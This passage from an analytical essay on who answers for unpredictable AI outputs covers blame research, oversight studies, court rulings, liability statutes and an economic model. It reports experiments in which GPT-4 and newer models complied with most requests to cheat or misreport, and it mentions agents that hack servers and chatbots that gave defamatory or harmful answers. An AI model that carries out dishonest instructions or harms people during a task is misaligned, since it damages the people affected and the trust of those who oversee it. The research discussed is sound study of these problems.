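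An operator can give its support agent a similar goal, such as keeping refund costs low, without writing a rule that tells it to reject valid claims. The die-roll results suggest that some managers who would refuse to write that rule would still set the goal. The results are weak evidence of how many managers would do so, because participants could gain at most 25 cents by cheating and no customer lost money.

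### Who carries out a dishonest request

Instructing an agent in ordinary language, as most operators do, led to much less cheating than using the dial. In a further study, 390 people wrote instructions for the same task, once for a person and once for a language model. By their own account, they asked for some cheating in about a quarter of the instructions, and they did not ask for significantly more of it from the model than from the person.

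People and GPT-4 differed more in how often they obeyed. When an instruction asked for as much cheating as possible, people complied 42 percent of the time and GPT-4 complied 93 percent of the time, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development. People often refused even though they had a financial reason to comply. The researchers repeated the comparison with a game in which participants reported their earnings and paid a 35 percent tax to the Red Cross. People complied with 26 percent of requests for full cheating in that game, compared with 61 percent for the machine. All the models in these experiments date from 2023 and 2024, so current ones may behave differently.

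Köbis and colleagues also tested warnings. A general reminder about fairness and integrity changed GPT-4's behaviour but had little effect on the three newer models. The most effective warning explicitly forbade misreporting and came at the end of the user's request. Because the models' answers varied, the researchers ran each request four times and used the median total. The median is a reasonable way to classify a model's usual behaviour, but it hides cheating that occurs in only one of the four runs.

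Another of their experiments more closely resembles how a company chooses a model. Participants saw the past reports of several agents and picked one to report for them. They preferred dishonest agents, and they were more likely to pick a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person. Someone who chooses an agent by its record is also choosing how likely it is to cheat, even if they never ask it to.

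### Dividing the blame

Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023), in *Blaming Humans and Machines*, studied how people react when an AI system makes a harmful decision. Across three studies, 1,153 participants rated how much they blamed the system, its developers and its users. The "users" in these studies are those who deploy the system to make decisions, so they are closer to operators than to the customer in the support example. The results don't show how people would divide blame between an operator and a customer who worded a request badly.

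The researchers varied whether the system gave a simple explanation of its decision. Giving an explanation had no effect on how much participants blamed anyone, although many writers hope that explanations will help to hold people responsible. When an explanation revealed that the system had based its decision on race or gender, participants blamed the developers and users more, but did not blame the system more. Lima and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which a machine's explanation of its mistake reduced the blame on its users, so the effect may depend on what the explanation reveals and who seems to have caused the problem.

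Blame for developers depended mostly on whether the decision seemed unfair, while blame for users depended more on how harmful it seemed. Neither had much effect on blame for the AI system, which depended on whether participants thought a machine could be blamed at all. Those who thought so blamed it as much as the people involved, and the rest did not blame it. If 40 percent of people in a poll blame the AI for an accident, the result may therefore reflect their view of machines more than the accident itself. The finding about blame for the AI is less secure than the others, because the researchers tried and failed to vary how autonomous the system seemed and relied partly on participants' written reasons instead.

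Lima and colleagues did not vary whether the decision was random. A researcher could test the effect of randomness on blame by telling one group that the support agent escalates every such message and another that it escalates one in five at random. Both groups would read about the same missed rent payment. If the second group blamed the operator less, operators could reduce public blame by pointing to the sampler, whether or not that is a good defence. Lima and colleagues also measured only blame, so their results provide no evidence about the asymmetry between credit and blame for generated work.

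Research on car crashes shows that people's judgements of blame can be an unreliable guide to who is responsible. *Meaningful human control of partially automated driving systems* (Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies in which people held drivers of partly automated cars disproportionately accountable, even when the system's limits left the driver little chance to respond. A company could exploit this tendency by putting a person nominally in charge. Participants who judge a described case also have nothing at stake, and a customer who has lost money, or a juror who has heard both sides for a week, may reach a different view.

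### How practitioners look at varying outputs

Whether an operator could have foreseen a bad output depends partly on how many outputs it looked at. In *Beyond One Output*, Reif, Yang and colleagues (2026) interviewed thirteen researchers who use language models for open-ended tasks such as writing stories or answering medical questions. Ten were PhD students, two worked in industry and one was a university faculty member.

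The participants agreed that a single output can be misleading. One complained that when she compared two models, an output from one could just as well have come from the other. Another had recruited her husband and a student to run prompts by hand in ChatGPT hundreds of times, looking for unusual answers. About 60 percent said they often started with an automatic score, but most found such scores a poor fit for their task and judged outputs by reading them in notebooks or plain text files. One participant who had used an automatic score admitted that it had seemed fine, so they "didn't look too closely".

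Participants often sampled five to ten outputs, because more were expensive to generate and tiring to read. For the support agent at a temperature of 1, ten runs of the refund message would miss escalation only about 10 percent of the time, but would miss a flat denial 83 percent of the time (0.981^10). Reading ten outputs is therefore a sensible way to learn what an agent usually does, but it can easily miss rare failures. Participants described such outliers as disproportionately important for safety.

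They also wanted the meaning to stay the same while the wording varied, but had no agreed way to measure this. One of them asked whether stories with different plots count as similar if they are all about a boy named Joe and a dog named Fido. An operator that promises "consistent" answers would have to define what counts as similar before anyone could hold it to the promise.

The study can't show how common these habits are, because it had only thirteen participants, recruited through one another. They were also experts, and ordinary users probably check less. Reif and colleagues cite Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, who found that people often kept or abandoned a prompt after seeing a single result. They also cite Swoopes and colleagues, who found that showing one response encouraged undue trust, while showing several helped people understand that the model's answers are probabilistic.

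Showing more outputs helps only if people can take them in. Reif and colleagues built a program that merges many outputs into one diagram, with branches where they differ, and compared it with a plain list in three online studies:

| Task | Participants in the comparison | More accurate format |
|---|---|---|
| Decide which of two sets of outputs is more varied | 36 | Diagram, by 12 percentage points |
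| Answer questions about one set of 20 outputs | 26 | List, by 6 points |
| Find specific differences between two sets of 20 | 40 | List, by 10 points |

The participants were members of the public playing the role of game designers, and the comparison excluded 18 of the 44 people who began the second task, because they had not completed it in both formats. The results still suggest that a reviewer who needs to catch one bad promise should read the actual answers, while an engineer checking whether a new prompt has made the agent more erratic may do better with a summary.

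### What organisations record

We can't judge whether the support agent's operator was unusually careless without knowing what other companies do. Jarmak draws on 164 scholarly works and 100 records from practitioners. This is a good way to collect practices, but it can't show what share of companies save the full context or name an owner for each agent. A survey could estimate that share by sampling companies at random and asking to see a log entry. Seeing the entry matters because a manager who is asked whether the company logs its agents will probably say yes, even if the log holds only final answers.

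There is some early evidence on whether teams can identify missing owners before release. *Towards Requirements Engineering for GenAI-Enabled Software* (Mao, Keung and colleagues, 2025) proposes a table that matches what a system does with the people who supervise it and marks where nobody has both control and understanding. Teams then write a requirement for each gap. In a user study, experts rated the resulting documents higher on average than those from a standard method on six of seven quality measures. Most participants were students, and nobody has yet tried the method on a real industrial project. Better documents also don't guarantee that anyone will be available to do the supervision they require.

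### Drivers who supervise a machine

Suryana and colleagues applied the philosophers' tracking and tracing conditions to interviews with 103 people who used Tesla's driver assistance systems, Autopilot and Full Self-Driving Beta. They analysed 99 of the interviews, which lasted 78 minutes on average. The interviewers had not asked about meaningful human control, so the researchers looked for relevant answers afterwards.

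To assess tracking, they searched for passages about four safety features, such as emergency braking, and checked whether each feature had worked as Tesla describes and whether the driver felt safe. Features that keep the car in its lane or monitor the blind spot met both tests in more than 80 percent of mentions. Emergency braking and collision warnings met them less often. No driver spoke well of a feature that had failed to work as described.

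An earlier analysis of the same interviews is less reassuring. In *User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems*, Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2024) compared what the car did with what the driver had expected when it braked, accelerated, changed lanes or kept its lane. Their counts add up to 50 cases in which the car did not do what the driver expected and the driver said how safe it felt. Drivers felt safe in 13 of them. Some were confident they could take over in time, and one thought the car was the better driver. The second reason is more worrying, because a supervisor who assumes the machine is right whenever it surprises her will not correct it when it is wrong.

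To assess tracing, Suryana and colleagues examined in their 2025 study whether drivers stayed alert with both hands on the wheel, were ready to correct the car, and accepted that they remained responsible. Drivers followed the safety rules inconsistently, their confidence varied, and the results depended on which system they used. This is useful evidence about supervision, but it doesn't fully test the tracing condition, which a designer could also meet. The researchers considered only drivers, because Tesla's terms make drivers responsible, and they interviewed no Tesla engineers. They also counted hands on the wheel as a sign of knowledge, although a driver may know the rule and ignore it.

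The drivers were also not typical. The researchers recruited them mostly through Tesla groups on social media, and Tesla had chosen the testers of Full Self-Driving Beta partly by their safety scores. The evidence about the drivers' attention came from their own reports.

In a proposition accompanying his dissertation, *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*, Suryana (2026) claims that a human operator will keep feeling responsible during automated driving only while the situation continuously seems potentially hazardous. The interviews alone can't establish that this is the only condition under which the feeling lasts. If he is even partly right, a clerk who has approved 500 correct refunds in a row will be a poor safeguard against the next wrong one. The refund system's operator could add known errors to her queue and count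 how many she catches, which would also show whether her approval is worth recording.

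## Court rulings and statutes on who answers for an output

If the customer with the missed rent payment sued, the operator could argue that its agent had acted on its own. Judges and legislators have been unreceptive to that argument. A defendant may still win by showing that it took reasonable care or that nobody believed the output, and the randomness of outputs can support either defense.

### "The chatbot did it"

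In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares after a death in the family. The chatbot answered that customers could travel first and apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt spent $1,630.36 on two tickets and applied within a week, but the airline refused because its policy did not allow applications after travel. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Rivers, 2024), British Columbia's small-claims tribunal ordered the airline to pay Moffatt $812.02, including interest and fees.

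Air Canada had argued that it wasn't liable for information from its representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers read this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, called it "a remarkable submission", and held that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website. The chatbot's link to a page with the correct policy didn't help the airline either, because customers had no reason to trust one part of the site more than another.

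Air Canada barely argued that its chatbot was unpredictable, and the argument didn't help. The airline gave the tribunal no information about the nature of the chatbot, so the decision doesn't show whether it sampled its answers. Moffatt's claim was for negligent misrepresentation, which requires a lack of reasonable care. A better prepared operator might do better by presenting tests in which its chatbot stated the policy correctly 9,999 times in 10,000, along with a program that checks promises of money. But Rivers also wrote that the airline was responsible for all the information on its website, and a tribunal that took this literally would find against even a careful operator.

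The Regional Court in Hamburg, Germany, made a similar decision about Grok, xAI's chatbot. Grok had posted on X that the campaign group Campact received taxpayers' money, which Campact denied. In September 2025, the court issued a preliminary injunction against xAI. The court treated the post as the company's own statement because the post had appeared on the account that xAI runs for Grok.

A German court can order a company to stop spreading a false claim even if the company was not at fault, so xAI could not have avoided such an order by proving it had taken great care. Random sampling also makes the order hard to obey, because a model with any chance of repeating the claim will probably do so eventually, whereas a newspaper can choose not to print it again. xAI would have to check every answer about Campact before posting it, and a filter can miss a paraphrase.

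In *Quoine v B2C2*, an older case from Singapore, a trading program sold cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate after a glitch, and the court looked at what the programmer had intended. The Business Times' *Who is accountable when an AI agent decides?* argues that this approach worked because the program followed its instructions exactly every time, and that it won't work for AI agents. The approach does fail for agents built on language models, but because nobody intended the specific result, which would be true with or without random sampling. A language model with a fixed seed can also do the same thing every time, and its programmer still has no particular action in mind.

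### California's ban on blaming the AI

Under section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, defendants who developed, modified or used AI that allegedly harmed someone may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They may still present evidence about causation, foreseeability or the fault of others.

When the California Senate Judiciary Committee examined the bill *AB 316 (Krell)* in June 2025, it knew of no defendant who had succeeded with the defence that an AI acted autonomously. Two business groups feared that the bill would also exclude evidence about how an AI system works. The version before the committee had no exception for such evidence, but the final statute has one. In an analysis on Mondaq, the law firm Jones Walker stresses that the statute doesn't create strict liability, under which a defendant pays even if it was careful.

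Suppose a company's health chatbot recommends a dangerous dose once in a million answers and handles ten million requests a year. A patient follows the advice and sues in California. State law bars the company from arguing that the AI did this by itself. Blaming chance probably wouldn't help either, because the statute defines AI as a system that generates outputs, and the sampler is part of that system. But the company can still argue that it could not have foreseen the answer, since a test of 10,000 runs would have had a 99% chance of missing it.

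The patient can reply that about ten people a year would get such an answer, and that dangerous medical advice is a familiar kind of failure. The dispute would then turn on precautions. American judges often compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent. Judge Learned Hand put this as a formula in 1947, according to which leaving out a precaution is negligent if

$$B < P \times L$$

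where *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* the probability of the harm and *L* the size of the loss. For a service with many users, *P* × *L* becomes the expected loss per year.

If each dangerous answer causes an average loss of $50,000, losses total $500,000 a year. A filter that catches 99 percent of these answers would prevent $495,000 of that. If it also wrongly blocks 1 percent of good answers, staff must handle 100,000 extra questions, which costs $200,000 at $2 each. The company was therefore careless to do without the filter. If the average loss were only $5,000, the filter would prevent $49,500 in losses at the same cost, and the company could defend its decision. Dangerous answers are equally rare in both cases, so their rarity alone can't show whether the company was negligent.

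If the developer had seen the dangerous answer in its own traffic and told no one, the company could also present this under the statute as evidence of the developer's comparative fault.

### When known unreliability helps the defendant

ChatGPT's reputation for making things up helped OpenAI win a defamation case. A journalist named Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving a gun-rights foundation, and it replied that the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzling the foundation's money. The lawsuit contained no such accusation. Walters sued OpenAI in 2023, in what Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats Defamation Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Hallucination* (2025) describes as apparently the first case of its kind. Judge Tracie Cason of a Georgia state court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025.

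*ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on the law professor Eric Goldman's blog, quotes the judge's reasons at length. Riehl had seen ChatGPT invent things before, had read its warnings, and knew that the version he was using predated the lawsuit. Within 90 minutes he had worked out that the accusation was false. She held that a reasonable reader in his position would not have taken the output as fact without checking it, so it did not defame Walters.

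Walters also argued that OpenAI was negligent to release a product that it knew would invent facts. The judge replied that this would be strict liability, because a developer would be liable for every mistake, however careful the developer had been. Walters also admitted that he had suffered no loss, which was another problem for his claim.

The ruling seems to reward unreliability, since readers have less reason to believe a chatbot they know often makes things up. But it depended heavily on this particular reader. OpenAI would have a much harder case if an employer had asked about a job applicant and rejected her because of an invented conviction. Eric Goldman's blog points out that such lawsuits would have no future if warnings were always enough, and that OpenAI largely sets the industry standard by which courts would judge whether it had taken enough care.

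Walters's negligence claim might have gone better if he had objected that the model invented accusations too often, rather than that it invented any at all. He offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher would have done. A future claimant could show that a competitor's model invents accusations a tenth as often, or that an inexpensive check on claims about named people would have caught the accusation at issue.

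### Blaming the design

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. He had used Character.AI, an app for talking with AI characters, and she alleged that the app manipulated him by passing its characters off as real people. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the federal court in central Florida let several of her claims go ahead. Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product* explains that, under the ruling, the app counts as a product if the alleged defect lies in its design, but not if the complaint concerns ideas or expressions within the app.

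This approach suits sampled outputs because a claimant can argue that the design made harmful conversations likely, without having to show that anyone chose or could have predicted a particular sentence. But design and expression are hard to separate, because a harmful reply is an expression that results from design choices. A court could ask whether a safer design, such as one with stricter settings for minors, would have made such replies rarer.

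The defendants also argued that the Constitution protects the chatbot's output as speech. Conway wrote that she was not prepared to accept this argument "at this stage". According to Futurism, she said the defendants had not explained why words strung together by a language model are speech. However, the Free Speech Center reports that she let the company rely on its users' right to receive speech. The parties settled in 2026, so no court decided whether the app was defective or had caused the death.

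In November 2025, the Regional Court in Munich considered both the design of OpenAI's model and its outputs in a suit brought by GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for songwriters. GEMA had sued because ChatGPT reproduced the lyrics of nine well-known German songs. The court held that the model itself stored the lyrics, and that storing them only as probabilities made no difference. It found the lyrics too long and complex to have been reproduced by chance. If a model that had never seen a song gave each correct next token a probability of 0.1, it would produce 50 correct tokens in a row once in 10^50 attempts, on average.

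OpenAI argued that users were responsible for the outputs because they wrote the prompts. The court rejected this argument because the prompts were simple and OpenAI had chosen the training data and designed the models. The outcome could have been different if a user had entered half of a song and asked for the rest word for word. The judgment was open to appeal.

### Europe's new product liability rules

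In the European Union, claims about defective AI will often rest on the new Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2026), in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, an economic study, note that the directive extends strict liability to software and AI systems. The injured person must still prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, which could be very hard for someone harmed by a single sampled answer. The directive therefore lets a court order the company to disclose relevant evidence once the claimant has made a plausible case. It also tells courts to presume some facts:

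| What the claimant shows | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The company failed to disclose relevant evidence as ordered | The product was defective |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | The product was defective |
| An obvious malfunction in foreseeable use caused the damage | The product was defective |
| The product was defective, and such defects typically cause this kind of damage | The defect caused the damage |
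| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, for example for technical reasons, and a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link, or both |

The company can rebut any of these presumptions with evidence. The directive's preamble lists having to explain an AI system's inner workings as an example of excessive difficulty. A patient injured after a health chatbot gave her a dangerous answer would therefore have to show that a defect probably caused her injury, but she would not need an attribution graph to do so. She could use screenshots of similar answers to other people, for example.

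Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, a product is defective if it is not as safe as people are entitled to expect. A court may have to apply this test to a chatbot that gives a dangerous answer once in a million times. The EU's Court of Justice dealt with a comparable question in 2015, under the old directive, when it held that if a series of pacemakers has a potential defect, a court may treat each one as defective without proof that the patient's own device had the fault. A court could treat a model with an unusually high rate of dangerous answers in the same way, but it would have to decide which rate is too high, perhaps by comparing the model with other products.

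The directive would not help the customer who missed her rent payment, because it covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property and the loss of private data, but not purely financial losses. It also states that information is not a product. In 2021, under the old directive, the Court of Justice rejected a claim against a newspaper that had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours when it should have been minutes. A developer might compare its chatbot's bad advice to the newspaper's. The injured person would answer that her complaint is about the software that generates such advice, much as Garcia's was about an app.

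Companies can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless national law excludes this defence. A developer has some chance of succeeding with it if the output was rare. But the defence depends on what science could have revealed, not on what the developer tested, so better methods of forecasting rare failures will make it harder to use.

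### When the evidence is missing

Air Canada relied on its contract terms but did not provide them, so Rivers rejected that defence. The airline also disputed Moffatt's claims without offering evidence of what the reduced fare would have been. Rivers drew an adverse inference, assuming that Air Canada withheld this evidence because it would not have helped its case, and accepted the figure of $380 per flight that an employee had given Moffatt.

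Rivers did not apply this inference to the chatbot, and did not need to, because Moffatt had kept a screenshot. But if the support agent's operator claimed that the agent had received the current refund policy on Friday evening and could not produce the context, a judge might well infer that the context contained the outdated policy. The inference is weaker if the operator never saved any contexts and can show that this was its normal practice, though a judge could still treat the lack of records as part of the carelessness.

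European courts may face the same problem. A company can disclose only the evidence it has, so one that never kept logs might avoid the presumption for failing to disclose them. But the missing logs would help the claimant show that proof is excessively difficult. According to the directive's preamble, a court should also presume a defect if a product lacks legally required logging. For high-risk systems, a breach of the AI Act's logging duties could therefore count against the company in a later damages claim.

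Good records can also help an operator win a case. Jones Walker's analysis on Mondaq recommends that operators preserve evidence of test results, permissions, approval gates and the configuration then in use. An operator could use its records to show that the delay was an accident if they showed that it had measured an escalation rate of 20 percent and staffed the queue accordingly. The same measurement would count against an operator that had left the queue unstaffed.

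### Agents that commit crimes

Criminal liability for unpredictable outputs is harder to establish because crimes usually require a guilty state of mind. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, for instance, prohibits intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) points out that intent is hard to prove against a company that did not know what its agent was doing. The law firm adds that American agency law treats a program as an instrument of whoever uses it, so an AI agent is not an agent in the legal sense.

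Two lawsuits over OpenAI's agents may test some of these rules. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, a nonprofit, is suing under California's laws on computer access and unfair competition. Florida's attorney general is suing OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, and wants the court to bar new models that lack third-party-approved safeguards.

On 1 October 2026, Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which Congress had not passed when Dickinson Wright described it on 9 November. *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, from the news site MeriTalk, summarises its rules. A developer would face civil and criminal liability if it knew, or had reason to know, that its agent was capable of hacking and failed to implement reasonable safeguards. An operator would be liable for knowingly running an agent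 that recklessly causes damage by hacking. (The AI AGENT Act, which Senator Mark Warner introduced in July 2026 according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), is a separate bill.)

The developer's rule works well for random outputs because a developer only has to know that its agents can hack, not which run will end in a break-in. After a few cyber tests, it could hardly deny knowing this. The operator's rule is less clear, because people are reckless when they consciously ignore a serious risk, and it's hard to say what this would mean for a program. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* quotes an earlier article in which Hawley described a rule for users who deploy agents "in a reckless way". That version is easier to apply because a court can ask what the operator knew about the odds and what access it gave the agent anyway.

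### What contracts change

Developers often use contracts to move the risk to operators. Dickinson Wright reports that the updated commercial terms of one of the largest developers make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. Suppose a shop's AI support agent wrongly tells a customer that a return is free, and the shop has to honour the promise. Under such terms, the shop probably could not recover the cost from the developer, even if the model caused the mistake.

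The terms don't bind the shop's customer, who never signed them. The Business Times makes this point about contracts in general. But the terms do determine which company ultimately bears the loss, so an operator may have to pay for a one-in-a-million output that only the developer had enough traffic to discover.

Some contracts move risk to the developer instead. In 2023, Microsoft promised to protect paying customers against copyright claims over material its AI generates. De Chiara and colleagues suggest that such a promise can attract customers and commits Microsoft to preventing infringements, since it has to pay for them. By the same reasoning, a developer that passes all liability to its customers has less reason to improve its model.

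### Who should pay?

Martin Hilbert, a communication professor at the University of California, Davis, proposes assigning responsibility across five layers of human choices. The Brighter Side of News' *New legal framework determines who's to blame for a rogue AI* lists them as the system's objective, its training, its deployment, the user's instructions and the care after release. For each layer, a court would ask who made the decision, whether it caused foreseeable harm, and how to divide responsibility. In the case of the missed rent payment, most of the blame would fall on deployment and care after release, because the operator supplied the escalation tool and nobody checked how long cases waited over the weekend.

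Hilbert's scheme identifies the relevant decisions well but, as he makes clear, can't calculate percentages of fault. For harms that nobody can divide, he draws on American toxic waste law, under which one polluter can be liable for the whole clean-up bill. He also proposes presuming that a company was careless when foreseeable harm occurs, unless it can show adequate care. This would help claimants who can't see the logs, and it would go further than the EU's directive, which requires some evidence of a defect or causal link.

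Daniel Gervais and John Nay, a law professor and a legal technology researcher, start from intention. As the analysis on Mondaq explains, they argue that courts already attribute intentions to companies, which have no minds, and can attribute an AI system's conduct to people or institutions without making the system a legal person. They list five factors for treating that conduct as intentional:

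- how far the system went beyond its instructions
- whether it kept pursuing a goal despite obstacles
- whether its design encouraged people to rely on it
- how hard its behaviour is to explain
- where it operates, for example with vulnerable users

Persistence is probably the best of these for telling a random slip from something more like a purpose. One odd payment could be chance, but it is much harder to blame chance when an agent tries four ways into a server, moving to the next each time one fails. Investigators could also restart the agent from the same point 1,000 times and count how often it tries to break in. It is less clear why conduct should seem more intentional because nobody can explain it. The lack of an explanation seems a better reason to make the company provide the evidence.

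Both proposals assume that someone can identify the people involved. Three researchers at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center worry about dangerous agents for which nobody is accountable, which they compare to wolves rather than dogs with owners. According to Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, one of them suggests digital dog tags that record an agent's owner and permissions. A tag would help trace an agent to its owner, as long as the agent can't remove it.

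### An economic model of liability

De Chiara and colleagues ask which rule would make developers and operators behave best. Their operator is a professional, such as a doctor, who uses advice from an AI system to choose between a safe treatment and a risky one. The system's accuracy is the probability that its advice rests on sound information, in which case the advice is right. Otherwise the system hallucinates, and its advice is right half the time. An accuracy of 0.5 therefore means that the advice is right 75 percent of the time. The doctor can pay to check the advice, which catches some hallucinations. The developer can pay to increase accuracy, but the doctor can't see whether it has done so.

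In one of the paper's numerical examples, the risky treatment is worth 4 to the doctor. Without screening, it harms the patient in 30 percent of cases. When that happens, the patient loses 20 and the doctor loses 4 in reputation. A check costs 0.2 and finds 80 percent of hallucinations.

If the doctor is liable, the paper's formulas imply that she checks any advice in favour of the risky treatment as long as accuracy is between 0.14 and 0.89. But the developer doesn't improve the system, because customers won't pay for an improvement they can't see. If the developer is liable, it invests in accuracy, but the doctor follows all such advice without checking it. Applying the formulas to two starting levels of accuracy gives these total benefits, after subtracting harm and costs:

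| Accuracy before the developer invests | Doctor liable | Developer liable |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.12 | 0.99 |
| 0.9 | 2.36 | 2.60 |

In the model, if the system's initial accuracy is below about 0.65, it is better to make the doctor liable, because the doctor's checks are worth more than the developer's improvements. Above that level, it is better to make the developer liable. At 0.9, for example, the doctor does not check under either rule, so only the developer's improvements matter. For activities that are worth the risk even without advice, making the developer liable is always better.

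Better checking by doctors can also lead a liable developer to invest less in accuracy. If the developer expects the doctor to catch 80 percent of hallucinations, each improvement in accuracy saves it only a fifth as much in damages as it would if the doctor caught none.

The paper doesn't test these theoretical results on real companies. Its model has a single developer without competitors and assumes that victims receive full compensation. The results also depend heavily on the assumption that customers can't see how accurate the AI is. If they could, the developer could charge for improvements, and making the doctor liable would give the best result. Independent tests of rented models would therefore strengthen the case for holding operators liable, at least if the tests measured the failures that matter to operators.

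De Chiara and colleagues also consider a rule that makes the operator liable unless she checked the advice, in which case the developer is liable. This rule encourages both parties to take care in many situations, but courts would need proof of the check. Some operators might also check only to escape liability, and if the rule were carelessly written, a clerk could satisfy it by clicking "approve" on every refund.

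Making certain parties pay regardless of fault still gives a company a reason to test its agent, because testing should reduce the number of accidents it pays for. The Business Times objects to such rules, arguing that a company that tested thoroughly would face the same exposure as one that did not, and so would stop testing. It is right only in that both companies would owe the same for a given accident. For the support agent, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 avoids about 18 denials per 1,000 messages. If each wrongful denial costs the operator $100, that saves about $1,800, whether or not anyone can prove fault. The incentive weakens when victims rarely sue or the company can't afford to pay.

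### Control and copyright

Control serves a different purpose in copyright law, where it helps determine who deserves rights in an output. In January 2025, the US Copyright Office concluded in the second part of its report *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* that prompts alone don't give users of current systems enough control to be authors. It reasoned that a prompt conveys ideas, while the system determines most of how the output expresses them. The Office also cited the many different outputs that the same prompt can produce as evidence that users lack control.

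Some people told the Office that they revise their prompts hundreds of times. It replied that each revision rolls the dice again, which gives them more outputs to choose from but no more control over each one. It also rejected a comparison with the painter Jackson Pollock. His paint landed partly by chance, but he chose the colours and layers and moved his own body to apply them. Users can still own what they contribute, such as a drawing they upload that remains visible in the result, or their own changes and arrangement.

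Fixing the seed wouldn't make the user an author. She could produce the same picture again, which would answer the argument that she lacks control because the outputs vary, but she still wouldn't have decided where the shadows fall. An artist who draws an outline and has the system colour it in controls the outline regardless of the seed.

A user can therefore be liable for publishing an output even if she had too little control over it to own it. Similarly, she can deserve blame for a bad text but little credit for a good one.
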